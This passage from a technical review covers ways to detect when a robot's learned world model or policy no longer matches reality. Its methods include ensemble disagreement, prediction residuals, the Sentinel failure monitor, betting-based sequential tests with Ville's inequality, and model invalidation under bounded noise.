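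They conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not help. That follows for extra members of the same design, which would learn the same shortcut. It is less certain for an ensemble that mixes designs, which they did not test, because a member that used the block's motion might disagree with the others on a slippery floor.

The experiment has other limits. The ensemble had only three members, each trained for about 5 percent as many steps as the released model and with more than twice its error on held-out data. Better training would change the alarm rates but is less likely to reverse the main comparison, which uses ratios between paired rollouts. The finding about ignored motion also holds for the released model. The probe's typical error of 4.8 pixels was uncomfortably large relative to the typical prediction error of 7.9 pixels, though correcting for the probe's bias made the slippery-floor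 effect slightly larger. The experiment covered only one simulated task, with no randomness in its physics.

A second slippery-zone experiment, with a different kind of world model, supports the result. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that drives at constant speed and chooses only how sharply to turn. Its world model learned its own image encoder from 1,500 trajectories instead of using a frozen one. Cao and Bansal then added a zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of disagreement across the track showed no visible difference between inside and outside the zone, but the residual rose sharply as soon as the car entered it.

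The same experiment showed a related weakness in another internal signal. One safety method measures the difference between a learned safety score and the value that the score should have according to the model's next prediction. When the car sped up, this difference stayed at zero for several steps because both numbers came from the same mistaken model.

### Unfamiliar conditions and long predictions

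None of this counts against disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in the narrow sense, where the relevant case is an unfamiliar input under unchanged rules. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tests this case on a simulated running robot, using five predictors that share a frozen encoder. It reports the rank correlation between disagreement and later prediction error, which is 1 if both put the cases in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, and 0.027 (95 percent interval −0.029 to 0.080) when they were random.

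So disagreement separated easy predictions from hard ones in familiar conditions but not in unfamiliar ones, where a robot needs it most. The low figure, however, describes only the order of cases within the unfamiliar group. Disagreement could still be higher across that whole group, and a simple threshold would then separate it from familiar cases. Khan and Šiljak found a weak effect of this sort. Unfamiliar action sequences multiplied physical error by 2.6 within ten steps and disagreement by only 1.2.

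Vakalis tried an obvious repair, adding a measure of how far the input lies from the training data. A score that weighted disagreement and distance equally helped slightly in the family of models used to design it, but did worse than disagreement alone in two other families, with correlations of 0.756 against 0.776 and 0.388 against 0.417. The losses were small but consistent across separately trained models, so engineers who want such a correction have to recheck it for each new kind of model.

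Disagreement also tracks error less closely as predictions reach further ahead. In the Push-T experiments, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56 one step ahead and 0.22 by step 15. Disagreement and error both tend to grow over long rollouts, which can make disagreement look more informative than it is. Khan and Šiljak found that a count of elapsed steps ranked the errors about as well as disagreement did.

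In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) describe a stranger failure in recurrent world models, which carry a running summary of the past from step to step. They started 50-step imagined rollouts from unfamiliar states in four simulated control tasks. Disagreement among the ensemble members began high and soon dropped to the level of familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The members agreed because the imagined trajectories had drifted back to situations that the training data covered well. The drift also made the models predict higher rewards than the simulator delivered.

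By contrast, an ensemble that predicted joint positions and velocities directly became unstable from an unfamiliar start, and its disagreement rose along with its error. That is a much more useful way to fail. The evidence for the drift comes partly from two-dimensional pictures of the models' internal states, which Berger and colleagues treat as observations, not firm findings. The drift did not recur in Push-T, where disagreement kept rising with the horizon and only stopped ranking the errors well. A designer can't assume either pattern without testing the model.

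### Whether disagreement measures ignorance at all

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes a more basic objection, that disagreement among ensemble members reflects how they were trained, not what they have yet to learn. The argument begins with a hidden coin toss J. All training examples come from region 0, where every label is a fresh coin toss unrelated to J. In region 1, the label equals J. Predicting a label in region 1 therefore carries one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic, because knowing J would remove it. A single observation from region 1 eliminates this uncertainty, but no amount of data from region 0 reduces it.

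A cart at the door of a new hall is in a similar position. If the new floor has nothing in common with the old one, another million stops in the old hall won't help predict the next stop, but one gentle stop inside the new hall will help a great deal. More data of the same kind therefore reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it comes from somewhere the candidate models make different predictions. Young accordingly divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the usual data can remove and a part that only data from a different source can remove.

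Two theorems compare this uncertainty with disagreement between the members. One assumes that the members can represent the ideal prediction, that only this prediction minimises the training loss, and that enough training brings every member to it. Under these assumptions, disagreement disappears as the members converge on the same prediction. In the coin example, all the members end up predicting fifty-fifty for region 1, so they agree even though none of them can predict the outcome.

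Young showed the collapse by training eight small networks on a noisy version of the example, in which labels in region 1 match J nine times out of ten. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but disagreement among the networks fell from 0.231 after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

The members can learn to answer fifty-fifty in region 1 only if their training includes answers from region 1. The theorem applies to predictors trained across many simulated problems, with a new toss of J in each. A cart trained in thousands of simulated warehouses would come close to this. An ensemble trained once on one cart's log would not, because the log doesn't determine what the members predict for a floor the cart has never touched.

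For that situation Young offers the other theorem, which concerns linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples and no noise in the data. Training fixes the weights only in the directions that the training inputs cover and leaves the rest at their random starting values. If those values have standard deviation α, the ensemble's variance at an input x is

α² · ‖Px‖²,

where Px is the part of x that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. An ideal Bayesian learner who began with a standard deviation of τ for each weight would report τ² · ‖Px‖². The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and α is just a setting that somebody chose to make training run well.

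This is a serious objection to reading disagreement as an amount of uncertainty, but a weaker one to using it as a ranking. Both formulas contain the same ‖Px‖², so in this linear model the ensemble ranks inputs by unfamiliarity in exactly the right order. A threshold set from disagreement on held-out data would also scale with α, so the arbitrary factor would cancel. Young notes that practical ensembles lie somewhere between the two theorems, and neither shows where a given deep network falls. Both theorems also assume a fixed world, so even an ensemble that met every condition for its disagreement to reflect uncertainty correctly would have no special way to detect a change such as a mopped floor.

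### Policies that predict no outcome

Some robots have no dynamics model. A generative robot policy learns from human demonstrations to map camera images directly to a sequence of movements. It samples from many plausible sequences and never predicts what the world will do next, so there is no prediction error to check.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a policy monitor that first appeared in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). Sentinel runs two detectors side by side and raises an alarm if either fires.

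One detector checks for erratic behaviour. A policy might plan sixteen movements, carry out eight, take a new observation and plan sixteen more, so that the last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. The detector samples many plans at both times, measures the statistical distance between the two sets over the moments they share, and adds up these distances over the run. It compares sets because a policy may have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, so two single samples could differ even when nothing is wrong.

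The alarm threshold is set from the totals recorded in successful runs. Agia proves that if a new run comes from the same distribution as those successes, the chance that this detector raises a false alarm at any point in the run is at most a chosen δ. The number of recorded runs limits how small δ can be. With ten successes, as in Agia's experiment on a physical robot, the next success has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9 percent) of a higher total than all of them, so no threshold within the range of the recorded totals can guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5 percent or less.

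The other detector looks for a robot that moves smoothly but makes no progress on its task. It uses a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, to judge whether the robot is failing. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o, released in 2024, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is tolerable when a robot has stalled but too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

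Sentinel caught more than 97 percent of failures across the simulated and physical tasks. In tests where robots mostly failed by making no progress, the consistency detector caught 44 percent of failures alone and 93 percent when paired with the second detector. On a physical robot that pushes a chair under a table, the two detectors together caught all ten failures and gave one false alarm in ten successful runs. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

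In a simulated box-closing task, the variance of the policy's own output, the nearest thing such a policy has to a confidence score, detected only 26 percent of failures. Three monitors that compared camera images with those from earlier successes raised false alarms, because an unfamiliar scene is a poor sign of failure when a policy generalises well. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41 percent of runs, and all three monitors flagged every one of those successes. The best version of the consistency detector correctly did not flag 93 percent of them.

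According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), the consistency detector typically registers high uncertainty when a policy settles on one course of action, even though making such a choice is normal. The later monitor proposed in that paper instead combines a check for runs of unfamiliar observations with a measure of how varied the planned actions are.

Even a perfect failure detector would not identify the cause of a failure. A slippery floor, a heavier chair, a smudged lens or a gap in the demonstrations could each produce jittery plans, so calling the plans "erratic" does not explain them. Agia notes that failure detection offers limited insight into why a policy fails. A robot would need some other signal to choose between the remedies that Kumar and colleagues matched to faulty sensors or faulty dynamics.

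A failure detector can also raise no alarm when the world has changed. If a policy still works on a wet floor, nothing has failed, and the lack of an alarm is correct for the task at hand. But a safety proof that assumed a dry floor no longer holds, and the robot may stop closer to the crossing the next time it stops on a wet floor.

### Before acting and after

The one large advantage of disagreement over the residual is that a planner can compute it before the robot moves, for each action it is considering. The residual can be computed only after the robot has acted and observed the result. For the cart with the double load, the spread of 0.62 metres is available as a warning at the loading bay, while the matching residual would not be available until somewhere near the crossing.

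The best evidence for acting on that warning comes from Seo and colleagues. They had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. A safety filter checked each proposed action and replaced it with a safer one if the world model predicted a failure. Their version also treated high disagreement as a failure to avoid. Over 1,000 random starting positions, the arm failed in 41 percent of runs with no filter, 30 percent with a filter that ignored disagreement, and 20 percent with theirs.

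The gain came with far more frequent interventions by their filter, about 38 percent of the time against 7 percent, and the share of runs that timed out rose from 1 to 8 percent. Cao and Bansal saw the same tendency in another simulated arm, which had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they altered the model's timing or delayed its images, the disagreement filter had the lowest failure rate of any they tried, but it often left the arm stalled.

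Seo and colleagues state that their framework assumes no unknown disturbances during operation. The statistical guarantee on their threshold limits how often the filter flags familiar trajectories, but not how many dangerous ones it misses. Within those limits, the evidence for disagreement is consistent. For predictions one step ahead in familiar conditions, disagreement identified the worst quarter on Push-T with a score of 0.80, where guessing scores 0.5. Block motion explains only part of this result, because disagreement still had a rank correlation of 0.41 with physical error after Khan and Šiljak held motion fixed.

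In Cao and Bansal's physical experiments, disagreement and the residual responded to different faults. A robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and the researchers replayed recorded throws under different safety filters. When the arm jerked the dustpan suddenly, the action was unfamiliar, and the disagreement filter rescued many throws that would have missed. When the world model received camera images ten steps out of date, each input still looked ordinary and disagreement stayed low. But the residual was high throughout, and a filter based on it rescued about twice as many throws as the best alternative.

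The paper acknowledges that its method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The delay before it reacts can be short. The paper's robot arm ran at 15 steps per second, and at that rate a cart moving at 2 metres per second travels about 13 centimetres between a prediction and the next check. The larger problem is that a residual reflects only what the last action tested. A cart rolling at a steady speed along a wet aisle may match its predictions perfectly until it brakes.

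A robot can compute both signals, and together they are more informative than either alone. High disagreement before a stop suggests that the braking model is extrapolating. A large residual after a stop on which the members agreed suggests that the rules governing braking have changed, but it isn't proof, because members trained on the same data can share an error from the start. A large residual may not even indicate a fault, since stops vary even on a dry floor and a cart that brakes hundreds of times a day will produce some large residuals by chance.

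## Testing whether reality has left the uncertainty set

To tell a change from bad luck, the cart must combine evidence from many stops. Testing each stop separately does not work. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the stops are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred stops on an unchanged floor is over 99 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A stricter test for each stop only delays the first false alarm, because the cart keeps braking.

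Kurečka and colleagues solve this with a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each move, it sets a payoff for every possible next state, and after the move it multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the state that occurred. It may only choose payoffs that would not increase its wealth on average under any process in the uncertainty set. If its wealth still becomes large, either the monitor has been very lucky or the true process lies outside the set.

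### Why false alarms stay rare

Let 𝒰 be the set of next-state distributions that the robust model admits after the history so far, and let e(x) ≥ 0 be the payoff if the next state is x. The bet is fair if

Σ_x p(x) · e(x) ≤ 1 for every p in 𝒰.

The wealth W_t after t moves is the product of the t payoffs. The monitor can base each bet on everything it has observed, as long as it fixes the bet before the next state appears. It raises an alarm as soon as W_t reaches 1/α, where α is the chosen limit on false alarms. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

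If the true process is in the set, the next state follows one of the distributions in 𝒰 whatever has happened so far, so the expected wealth after the next move is at most the present wealth. The expected wealth at any time is therefore at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 has a probability of at most 1/20 of reaching 20, because a higher probability would push the mean above 1. This bound covers one moment chosen in advance, but a monitor checks its wealth after every move.

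To cover every moment at once, imagine that the monitor stops betting when its wealth reaches 1/α and keeps the money. A payoff of 1 for every outcome is a fair bet, so the expected wealth at any later time T is still at most 1. In every run with an alarm by time T, the monitor still holds at least 1/α. Therefore

1 ≥ E[wealth at T] ≥ (1/α) · Pr(alarm by T),

and the probability of an alarm by time T is at most α. Since T does not appear in this bound, it holds for a run of any length:

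Pr(W_t ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

This is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Jean Ville's 1939 work. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes it as a version of Markov's inequality that holds uniformly over time. The argument still holds if the environment isn't Markov or its probabilities change, and the monitor can choose its bets in any way, as long as each one is fair.

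The true false-alarm rate can be well below α. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives the example of a 5 percent test that falsely rejects only 3.2 percent of the time. It shows that someone who fixes the number of observations in advance can sometimes use a threshold below 1/α and detect problems sooner, but may lose the false-alarm guarantee by continuing past that number.

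### The robot in the wind

In the example of the robot on a line of cells, the uncertainty set allows intended moves to succeed with probability 0.65 to 0.85, but the wind raises the success rate of rightward moves to 0.95. Kurečka and colleagues consider a bet that pays 1.1 if a rightward move succeeds and 0.4 if the robot slips. The highest expected payoff within the set occurs at a success rate of 0.85 and is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. In the wind, the expected payoff rises to 1.065.

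A high expected payoff isn't enough, because the wealth is the product of the payoffs. Another fair bet pays 1/0.85, about 1.18, for a success and nothing for a slip. Its expected payoff in the wind is higher, about 1.12, but a single slip reduces the wealth to zero permanently. With this bet, the monitor reaches the alarm threshold of 20 only if the first 19 attempts all succeed. That happens 38 percent of the time in the wind and 4.6 percent of the time at a success rate of 0.85, the highest in the set, which is just within the 5 percent limit.

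The useful measure is the average growth in log-wealth per move. For the bet that pays 1.1 and 0.4, it is

0.95 · ln(1.1) + 0.05 · ln(0.4) ≈ 0.045.

An alarm needs a log-wealth of ln(20), about 3.0, so it takes about 67 moves.

The best fixed bet divides the true probability of each outcome by its probability under the closest admitted distribution. For rightward moves, it pays 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.118 for a success and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.333 for a slip. At a success rate of 0.85 the expected payoff is exactly 1, and at any lower rate it is less. In the wind, log-wealth grows by

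0.95 · ln(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.15) ≈ 0.0507

per move, and an alarm takes about 59 moves. For leftward moves the wind lowers the success rate to 0.55, below the floor of 0.65, so the best monitor bets on slips. It pays 0.55/0.65 ≈ 0.846 for a success and 0.45/0.35 ≈ 1.286 for a slip, gains about 0.0212 per move and needs about 141 moves.

The figure of 67 moves comes from the paper. The 59 and 141, like the values in the table below, are calculated from the same formula with α = 0.05.

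| True success rate | Best growth in log-wealth per move | Moves until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0507 | 59 |
| 0.70 | 0 | no alarm due |
| 0.64 | 0.0002 | about 13,700 |
| 0.60 | 0.0054 | 556 |
| 0.55 | 0.0212 | 141 |

A more sophisticated monitor can't beat these times on average. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (Sethi, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the expected detection time of every valid test that is certain to detect the mismatch eventually. The bound is ln(1/α) divided by the best growth rate, minus a correction that does not depend on α. The correction is zero when successive outcomes are independent, as they are for a robot that always tries to move the same way.

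The formula also shows that detection time grows slowly as the limit on false alarms gets stricter. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 makes false alarms fifty times rarer but raises the detection time for the rightward wind only from 59 moves to 136.

### Changes hidden inside the set

Suppose wear on the robot's wheels lowers its success rate from 0.75 to 0.70. A process with a success rate of 0.70 is still in the uncertainty set, so any valid monitor must have a probability of at least 1 − α of raising no alarm during the entire run, however long it lasts.

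Such a change can quadruple the robot's risk of ending in the open stairwell without giving the monitor any grounds for an alarm. On the trip from cell 10 to the charger, with the stairwell at cell 13, that risk is about 4 percent at a success rate of 0.75, 8 percent at 0.70 and 16 percent at 0.65. The guarantee of at least an 84 percent chance of reaching the charger still holds, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the robot performs as well as it did last month.

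A change just outside the set is nearly as hard to detect. At a success rate of 0.64, the robot would need about 13,700 leftward moves to detect the change, almost twice the 7,458 moves it took to learn the set. Narrowing the margin from ±0.1 to ±0.05 would help with larger changes, cutting the detection time for the rightward wind from 59 moves to 32, but a success rate of 0.70 would still lie on the set's edge.

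The bound α also assumes that the set initially contained the true process. If the procedure that learned the set has a probability δ of producing one that excludes the true process, the chance of an alarm in an unchanged world is at most α + δ. With 95 percent confidence intervals and a monitor set to α = 0.05, that limit is 10 percent, so an engineer who wants a limit of 5 percent has to divide it between α and δ.

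### Four design choices

The best bet requires the true success rate, which the monitor does not know. A practical monitor has to learn from the run itself which bets pay. Kurečka and colleagues divide the design of such a monitor into four choices:

- The features are the parts of the history that the monitor uses, such as the robot's cell, its action or the probabilities predicted by the model.
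- The parameterisation is a formula that turns the features and some adjustable parameters into a weight for each possible next state.
- The bet construction turns these weights into payoffs that are fair for every distribution in the set.
- The learning component adjusts the parameters as observations arrive.

The false-alarm guarantee depends only on how the bets are constructed. A neural network could supply the weights, and if it learned nothing useful, the monitor would be slow to detect a mismatch but would still keep false alarms within the limit.

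The paper studies two ways to construct bets. The scale construction divides all the weights by the largest average weight that any distribution in the set can produce. Reverse information projection treats the normalised weights as an estimate q of the true next-state distribution. It finds the distribution p* in the set that is closest to q, meaning the p that minimises Σ q(x) · ln(q(x)/p(x)), and sets the payoff to q(x)/p*(x). The payoffs of 0.95/0.85 and 0.05/0.15 come from this rule. For interval models, p* can be found quickly by multiplying every probability in q by the same constant, clipping each result to its allowed range, and adjusting the constant until the total is one.

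When the estimate q lies inside the set, the closest distribution in the set is q itself, so every payoff is 1 and the monitor's wealth stays the same. This helps a robot that may work normally for months before anything goes wrong. By contrast, the fixed bet that detects the rightward wind in 59 moves loses about 0.19 of log-wealth per move when there is no wind. After 100 calm moves its log-wealth would be about −19, and the wind would then have to blow for roughly 436 moves to trigger an alarm.

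Resetting the wealth to 1 every morning would limit such losses, but each day would then have its own false-alarm probability of up to α. With α = 0.05, daily resets could produce up to 18 false alarms a year on average. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can open new betting accounts during a run. It raises an alarm when the accounts' total wealth reaches the threshold, so a single false-alarm limit covers the whole run.

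### Whether betting is enough

Some tests of a set of processes cannot take the form of a betting game. Suppose a model's only assumption is that every move succeeds with the same unknown probability, anywhere from 0 to 1. A run of 500 successes followed by 500 slips would be strong evidence against it. But a bet would have to be fair at a success rate of 1 and also at 0, so neither outcome could pay back more than the stake, and the bettor's wealth could never grow. Statisticians handle such cases with a more general tool, the e-process.

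Kurečka and colleagues prove that this difficulty does not arise for polytopic robust models. A polytope is the set of all mixtures of finitely many distributions, and every interval model has this form. For any valid monitor of such a model, some betting monitor has the same limit on false alarms and raises its first alarm at least as early as the original on every history the model allows. They also prove that, for every fair bet against a polytope, reverse information projection can produce a bet whose payoffs are at least as high for every outcome.

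The proof requires that the model can use a different admitted distribution after each history. If two processes belong to the set, so does one that follows the first for an hour and then switches to the second. The monitor therefore cannot count such a switch as evidence that reality has left the set. A robot whose success rate jumps between 0.66 and 0.84 every few minutes is consistent with the set, even if the designer believed the rate was constant. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable betting monitor exists. Finding one that is fast in practice depends on the features and how the monitor learns.

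### Counting transitions, scoring predictions or using coordinates

Earlier monitors use very different features. *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains* (Fields, Javidi and Shekhar, 2025) tests whether data come from one fully specified Markov chain. Before each move, the test estimates the transition probabilities from the moves so far. After the move, it multiplies the wealth by the estimated probability of the state that occurred, divided by the specified chain's probability for that state.

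Sethi and colleagues extend this kind of test to sets of Markov chains. Their test counts every transition, finds the chain in the set that best fits the counts, and rejects the set if even that chain fits too badly. They prove that its expected detection time approaches the lower bound as α shrinks towards zero. At practical values of α, the test can require far more evidence than it needs to keep the false-alarm probability below α. In one experiment with α = 0.05 and a five-state chain from the set, they estimated that probability at around 10⁻³⁰. In another experiment, the average detection time grew from 666 steps with 32 states to 2,517 with 64 and 9,701 with 128. The test assumes that the environment is itself a Markov chain that keeps returning to every state.

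A monitor that learns each transition separately can in principle detect any mismatch, but it has to detect the wind separately in every cell. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) instead pools all observations into one number. Its monitor scores each prediction against the state that followed and maintains a confidence interval, valid at all times, for the average expected score. One of the scores it uses is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others.

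This can go wrong on the windy line. A model that predicts success with probability 0.75 scores 0.125 when the move succeeds and 1.125 when the robot slips, so its expected score in calm conditions is 0.375. In the wind, the expected score is 0.175 for rightward moves and 0.575 for leftward moves. If the robot moves only to the right, its model's score improves even though the model has become wrong. If it moves left and right equally often, the average score is 0.375, the same as in calm conditions.

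Henzinger and colleagues designed their monitor to estimate how well a single model predicts, not to test whether a set contains the truth. They also offer versions that compare two models or give more weight to chosen states and transitions. In their experiments, the comparison often identified the better of two models within a few hundred observations, although some pairs remained undecided after 1,000. A version that gave weight only to rightward moves could detect the wind, but its designer would have to know that those moves mattered.

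Kurečka and colleagues compare these approaches on a line of 13 cells where the robot tries to move left 90 percent of the time. They adapted the score-based monitor to test a set. The table gives the average number of steps until an alarm at α = 0.05.

| What the monitor uses | Best fixed parameters | Learning during the run |
|---|---|---|
| The true wind, known in advance | 130 | not applicable |
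| Predicted probabilities and the robot's coordinates | 175 | 350 |
| Scores of the model's predictions | 650 | 1,200 |
| Each transition separately | not applicable | 2,100 |

The growth rates calculated earlier predict about 124 steps for a monitor that is given the wind. The paper's 130 is slightly higher, as expected, because wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. Coordinates work well because "further right" means the same thing in every cell, so evidence from one cell counts in all the others.

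### The mixture of linear monitors

The monitor in the table that uses coordinates is an example of the paper's own design, the mixture of linear monitors. Each possible next state x has a list of features φ_x, and a parameter vector θ determines how much each feature counts. The weight for x is

w_x = exp(φ_x · θ).

A positive parameter for the coordinate, for example, puts more weight on the right-hand neighbour wherever the robot is. Before the run starts, the program draws 300 random values of θ. Each value starts with a wealth of 1 and has its own sequence of fair bets, and the monitor raises an alarm when their average wealth reaches 1/α. An average of fair bets is fair, so Ville's inequality still applies. As the run proceeds, the values whose bets succeed come to hold most of the wealth and increasingly determine the average.

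Averaging can dilute strong evidence in one component with weaker evidence from the others, as *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) also points out in a related setting. If the bets succeeded for only one of the 300 parameters and the rest lost everything, that parameter's wealth would have to reach 6,000 before the average reached 20, a log-wealth of 8.7 instead of 3.0. In practice, the bets usually succeed for several parameters. On the windy line, learning doubled the detection time from 175 steps to 350.

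Kurečka and colleagues prove that after T steps the log-wealth of an exact mixture, which averages over all values of θ, trails that of any fixed parameter θ* by at most

‖θ*‖² / (2σ²) + d · ln(1 + 2BTσ) + d/2.

Here d is the number of parameters, B is the largest size of any feature and σ is the standard deviation of the distribution of θ. The gap grows logarithmically with time, while the evidence against a persistent mismatch grows linearly, so the delay it causes becomes relatively unimportant when α is very small. The bound is too loose to be useful at ordinary values of α. With two parameters, features no larger than 1, σ = 1 and 350 steps, it allows a gap of at least 14, but an alarm at α = 0.05 requires a log-wealth of only 3.0. The theorem also does not directly apply to the 300 random draws that the program uses. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on its experiments.

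### Results on 925 cases

The experiments cover 23 simulated environments. Eighteen are Markov chains from a standard collection for verification software, which includes communication protocols and a simulated die. The researchers generated data from each original chain and distorted the model in nine ways, for example by swapping the largest and smallest probabilities. The other five environments are grids and lines in which the actual environment has wind that the model leaves out. Varying the width of the uncertainty set as well gives 925 cases, each run 300 times for 10,000 steps.

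The false-alarm rate stayed below the 5 percent limit in all 148 cases where the true process was consistent with the model. To judge detection, the researchers used an oracle, a betting monitor given the true probabilities. It raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. The following table shows how the other monitors did on those runs, with both earlier designs adapted to use reverse information projection.

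| Monitor | Mismatches missed | Mixture alarmed earlier | Mixture alarmed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of linear monitors, using predicted probabilities | 5.0% | | |
| Score-based | 15.8% | 35.3% | 11.6% |
| Separate transitions | 21.5% | 20.4% | 12.0% |

The two monitors tied in most of the remaining runs. The mixture's clearest advantage is that it detects more mismatches. Counting transitions was competitive in small models and wherever the robot kept revisiting the same states.

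The percentages in the table leave out runs in which even the oracle, a monitor given the truth, raised no alarm within 10,000 steps. Excluding the consistent cases, there were almost 23,000 such runs, about one in ten of all runs with a real mismatch. The mismatches in these runs were presumably slight or in states that the system seldom visited.

Features made the largest difference in the windy environments, where the oracle raised an alarm in 7,220 runs. A mixture that used coordinates detected nearly twice as many of these mismatches as the mixture without them. It also detected 3.0 times as many as the score-based monitor and 5.6 times as many as the monitor of separate transitions. When both the mixture with coordinates and a competitor raised an alarm, the mixture was at least three times as fast at the median. The original test by Sethi and colleagues detected none of these mismatches.

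This comparison favours coordinates, because the researchers simulated a wind that blows the same way everywhere. An engineer who expects drafts when the actual change is a worn wheel might choose features that do not help. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, but detection could take far longer. All the environments are simulated. They also have finitely many states, so the method does not yet apply directly to a cart's continuous speed and stopping distance unless someone divides them into ranges. Computing time is not an obstacle, since the mixture took about 6.5 milliseconds per step on one processor core in the slowest environment.

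### What an alarm proves

With α = 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent in a run where the true process is in the set. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common mismatches are, so an alarm is not necessarily 95 percent certain to be right. Suppose 10 of 1,000 robots have a mismatched model and the monitor detects all ten. The other 990 could produce up to 50 false alarms, so most of the alarms might be false. With α = 0.001, there would be about one false alarm. As the detection times for the wind showed, the stricter limit may delay detection by only a few dozen moves.

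A real mismatch may also be harmless. The wind that triggers an alarm after 59 moves helps a robot that only needs to travel right. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore monitor the safety argument instead of the model. Their method applies to proofs based on a certificate, a function of the state that must fall by a certain amount on average at each step. In their example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target with probability 3/4 and slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4, so its distance to the target should fall by 0.005 per step on average. The monitor bets on slips and gains wealth if the distance falls more slowly than that.

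Such a monitor raises no alarm for changes that leave the certificate valid. When it does raise one, the proof no longer applies, but the robot may still be safe for reasons the proof does not cover. For example, on a slope where the robot slips 40 percent of the time, it violates the certificate but continues to approach its target, only more slowly.

A correct alarm from the betting monitor shows only that the true process was outside the uncertainty set at some point before the alarm, possibly from the first day. In the experiments by Kurečka and colleagues, every mismatch was present from the first step, so none of the alarms was evidence of a change during the run. Wealth that stays near 1 for months and then climbs is more suggestive of a change, but the same pattern appears when a robot first enters a corridor that its model always described wrongly. Showing that the world has changed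 requires comparing earlier and later outcomes in similar situations. Conformal martingales, another kind of betting test, make this comparison, but they assume that the order of the observations would not matter in an unchanged world, and for a moving robot it usually does.

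## Guaranteed detection under bounded noise, and actions that expose a change

When a betting monitor raises an alarm, there is always a small chance that the alarm is false. An engineer who can put hard limits on the noise can rule out false alarms, as long as those limits are right. The test is whether any permitted combination of parameters and noise could have produced the recorded data. If none could, the model is wrong. Control engineers call this test model invalidation, and they first used it to reject bad models before designing controllers around them. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harirchi and Ozay, 2017) runs it continuously on a working system to detect faults.

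Suppose the cart coasts along a level aisle with its motor off, and let x be its speed in kilometres per hour. One second later its speed is

x′ = a·x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

where a is the fraction of its speed that the cart keeps and w is noise. In a healthy cart, a lies between 0.8 and 0.9. A dragging brake lowers it to between 0.6 and 0.7.

| Speed now | Next speed, healthy cart | Next speed, dragging brake |
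|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 1.9 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.9 to 4.6 | 2.9 to 3.6 |

At 5 km/h, a single reading is enough to rule out at least one model. A next speed of 3.3 rules out the healthy model, and 4.2 rules out the dragging brake. A next speed of 3.75 rules out both, so something has happened that neither model describes. At 1 km/h, a reading of 0.75 fits either model. The ranges stop overlapping when the lowest healthy speed exceeds the highest faulty one, 0.8x − 0.1 > 0.7x + 0.1, which means x > 2.

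### The search for an explanation

If the speed sensor is itself slightly wrong, the readings can't be checked one by one, because each true speed has to fit both its own reading and the speeds before and after it. A computer instead searches for one history that explains the whole record. For readings y₀, y₁, … and a sensor error of at most e, it looks for speeds x_k, fractions a_k and noise values w_k that satisfy, at every step,

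x_{k+1} = a_k·x_k + w_k, 0.8 ≤ a_k ≤ 0.9, |w_k| ≤ 0.1, |y_k − x_k| ≤ e.

The only question is whether a solution exists. As with trace conformance, the model has to account for the entire sequence.

The product a_k·x_k makes the search hard because both factors are unknown. Harirchi and Ozay replace it with a linear expression, which for the cart is 0.85·x_k + z_k, where |z_k| ≤ 0.05·|x_k|. Everything is then linear except the absolute values, which are handled by adding a yes-or-no variable for the sign of each speed. More yes-or-no variables cover machines that switch between modes, such as a pump that may be on or off without the monitor receiving that information. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem with good commercial solvers. Harirchi and Ozay prove that, for systems whose states stay within known bounds, the program has no solution exactly when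 the data are inconsistent with the model.

The guarantee holds only if the noise stays within the assumed limits. If the noise is actually Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.033 km/h, the limit of 0.1 km/h is three standard deviations, and about one noise value in 370 exceeds it. Readings from a healthy cart that is barely moving would then refute the healthy model about every six minutes. Doubling the limit to 0.2 km/h increases the time between these false alarms to about 16 years, but the cart then has to exceed 4 km/h instead of 2 km/h before the ranges separate. A betting monitor tolerates outliers better, since one surprising reading only changes its wealth.

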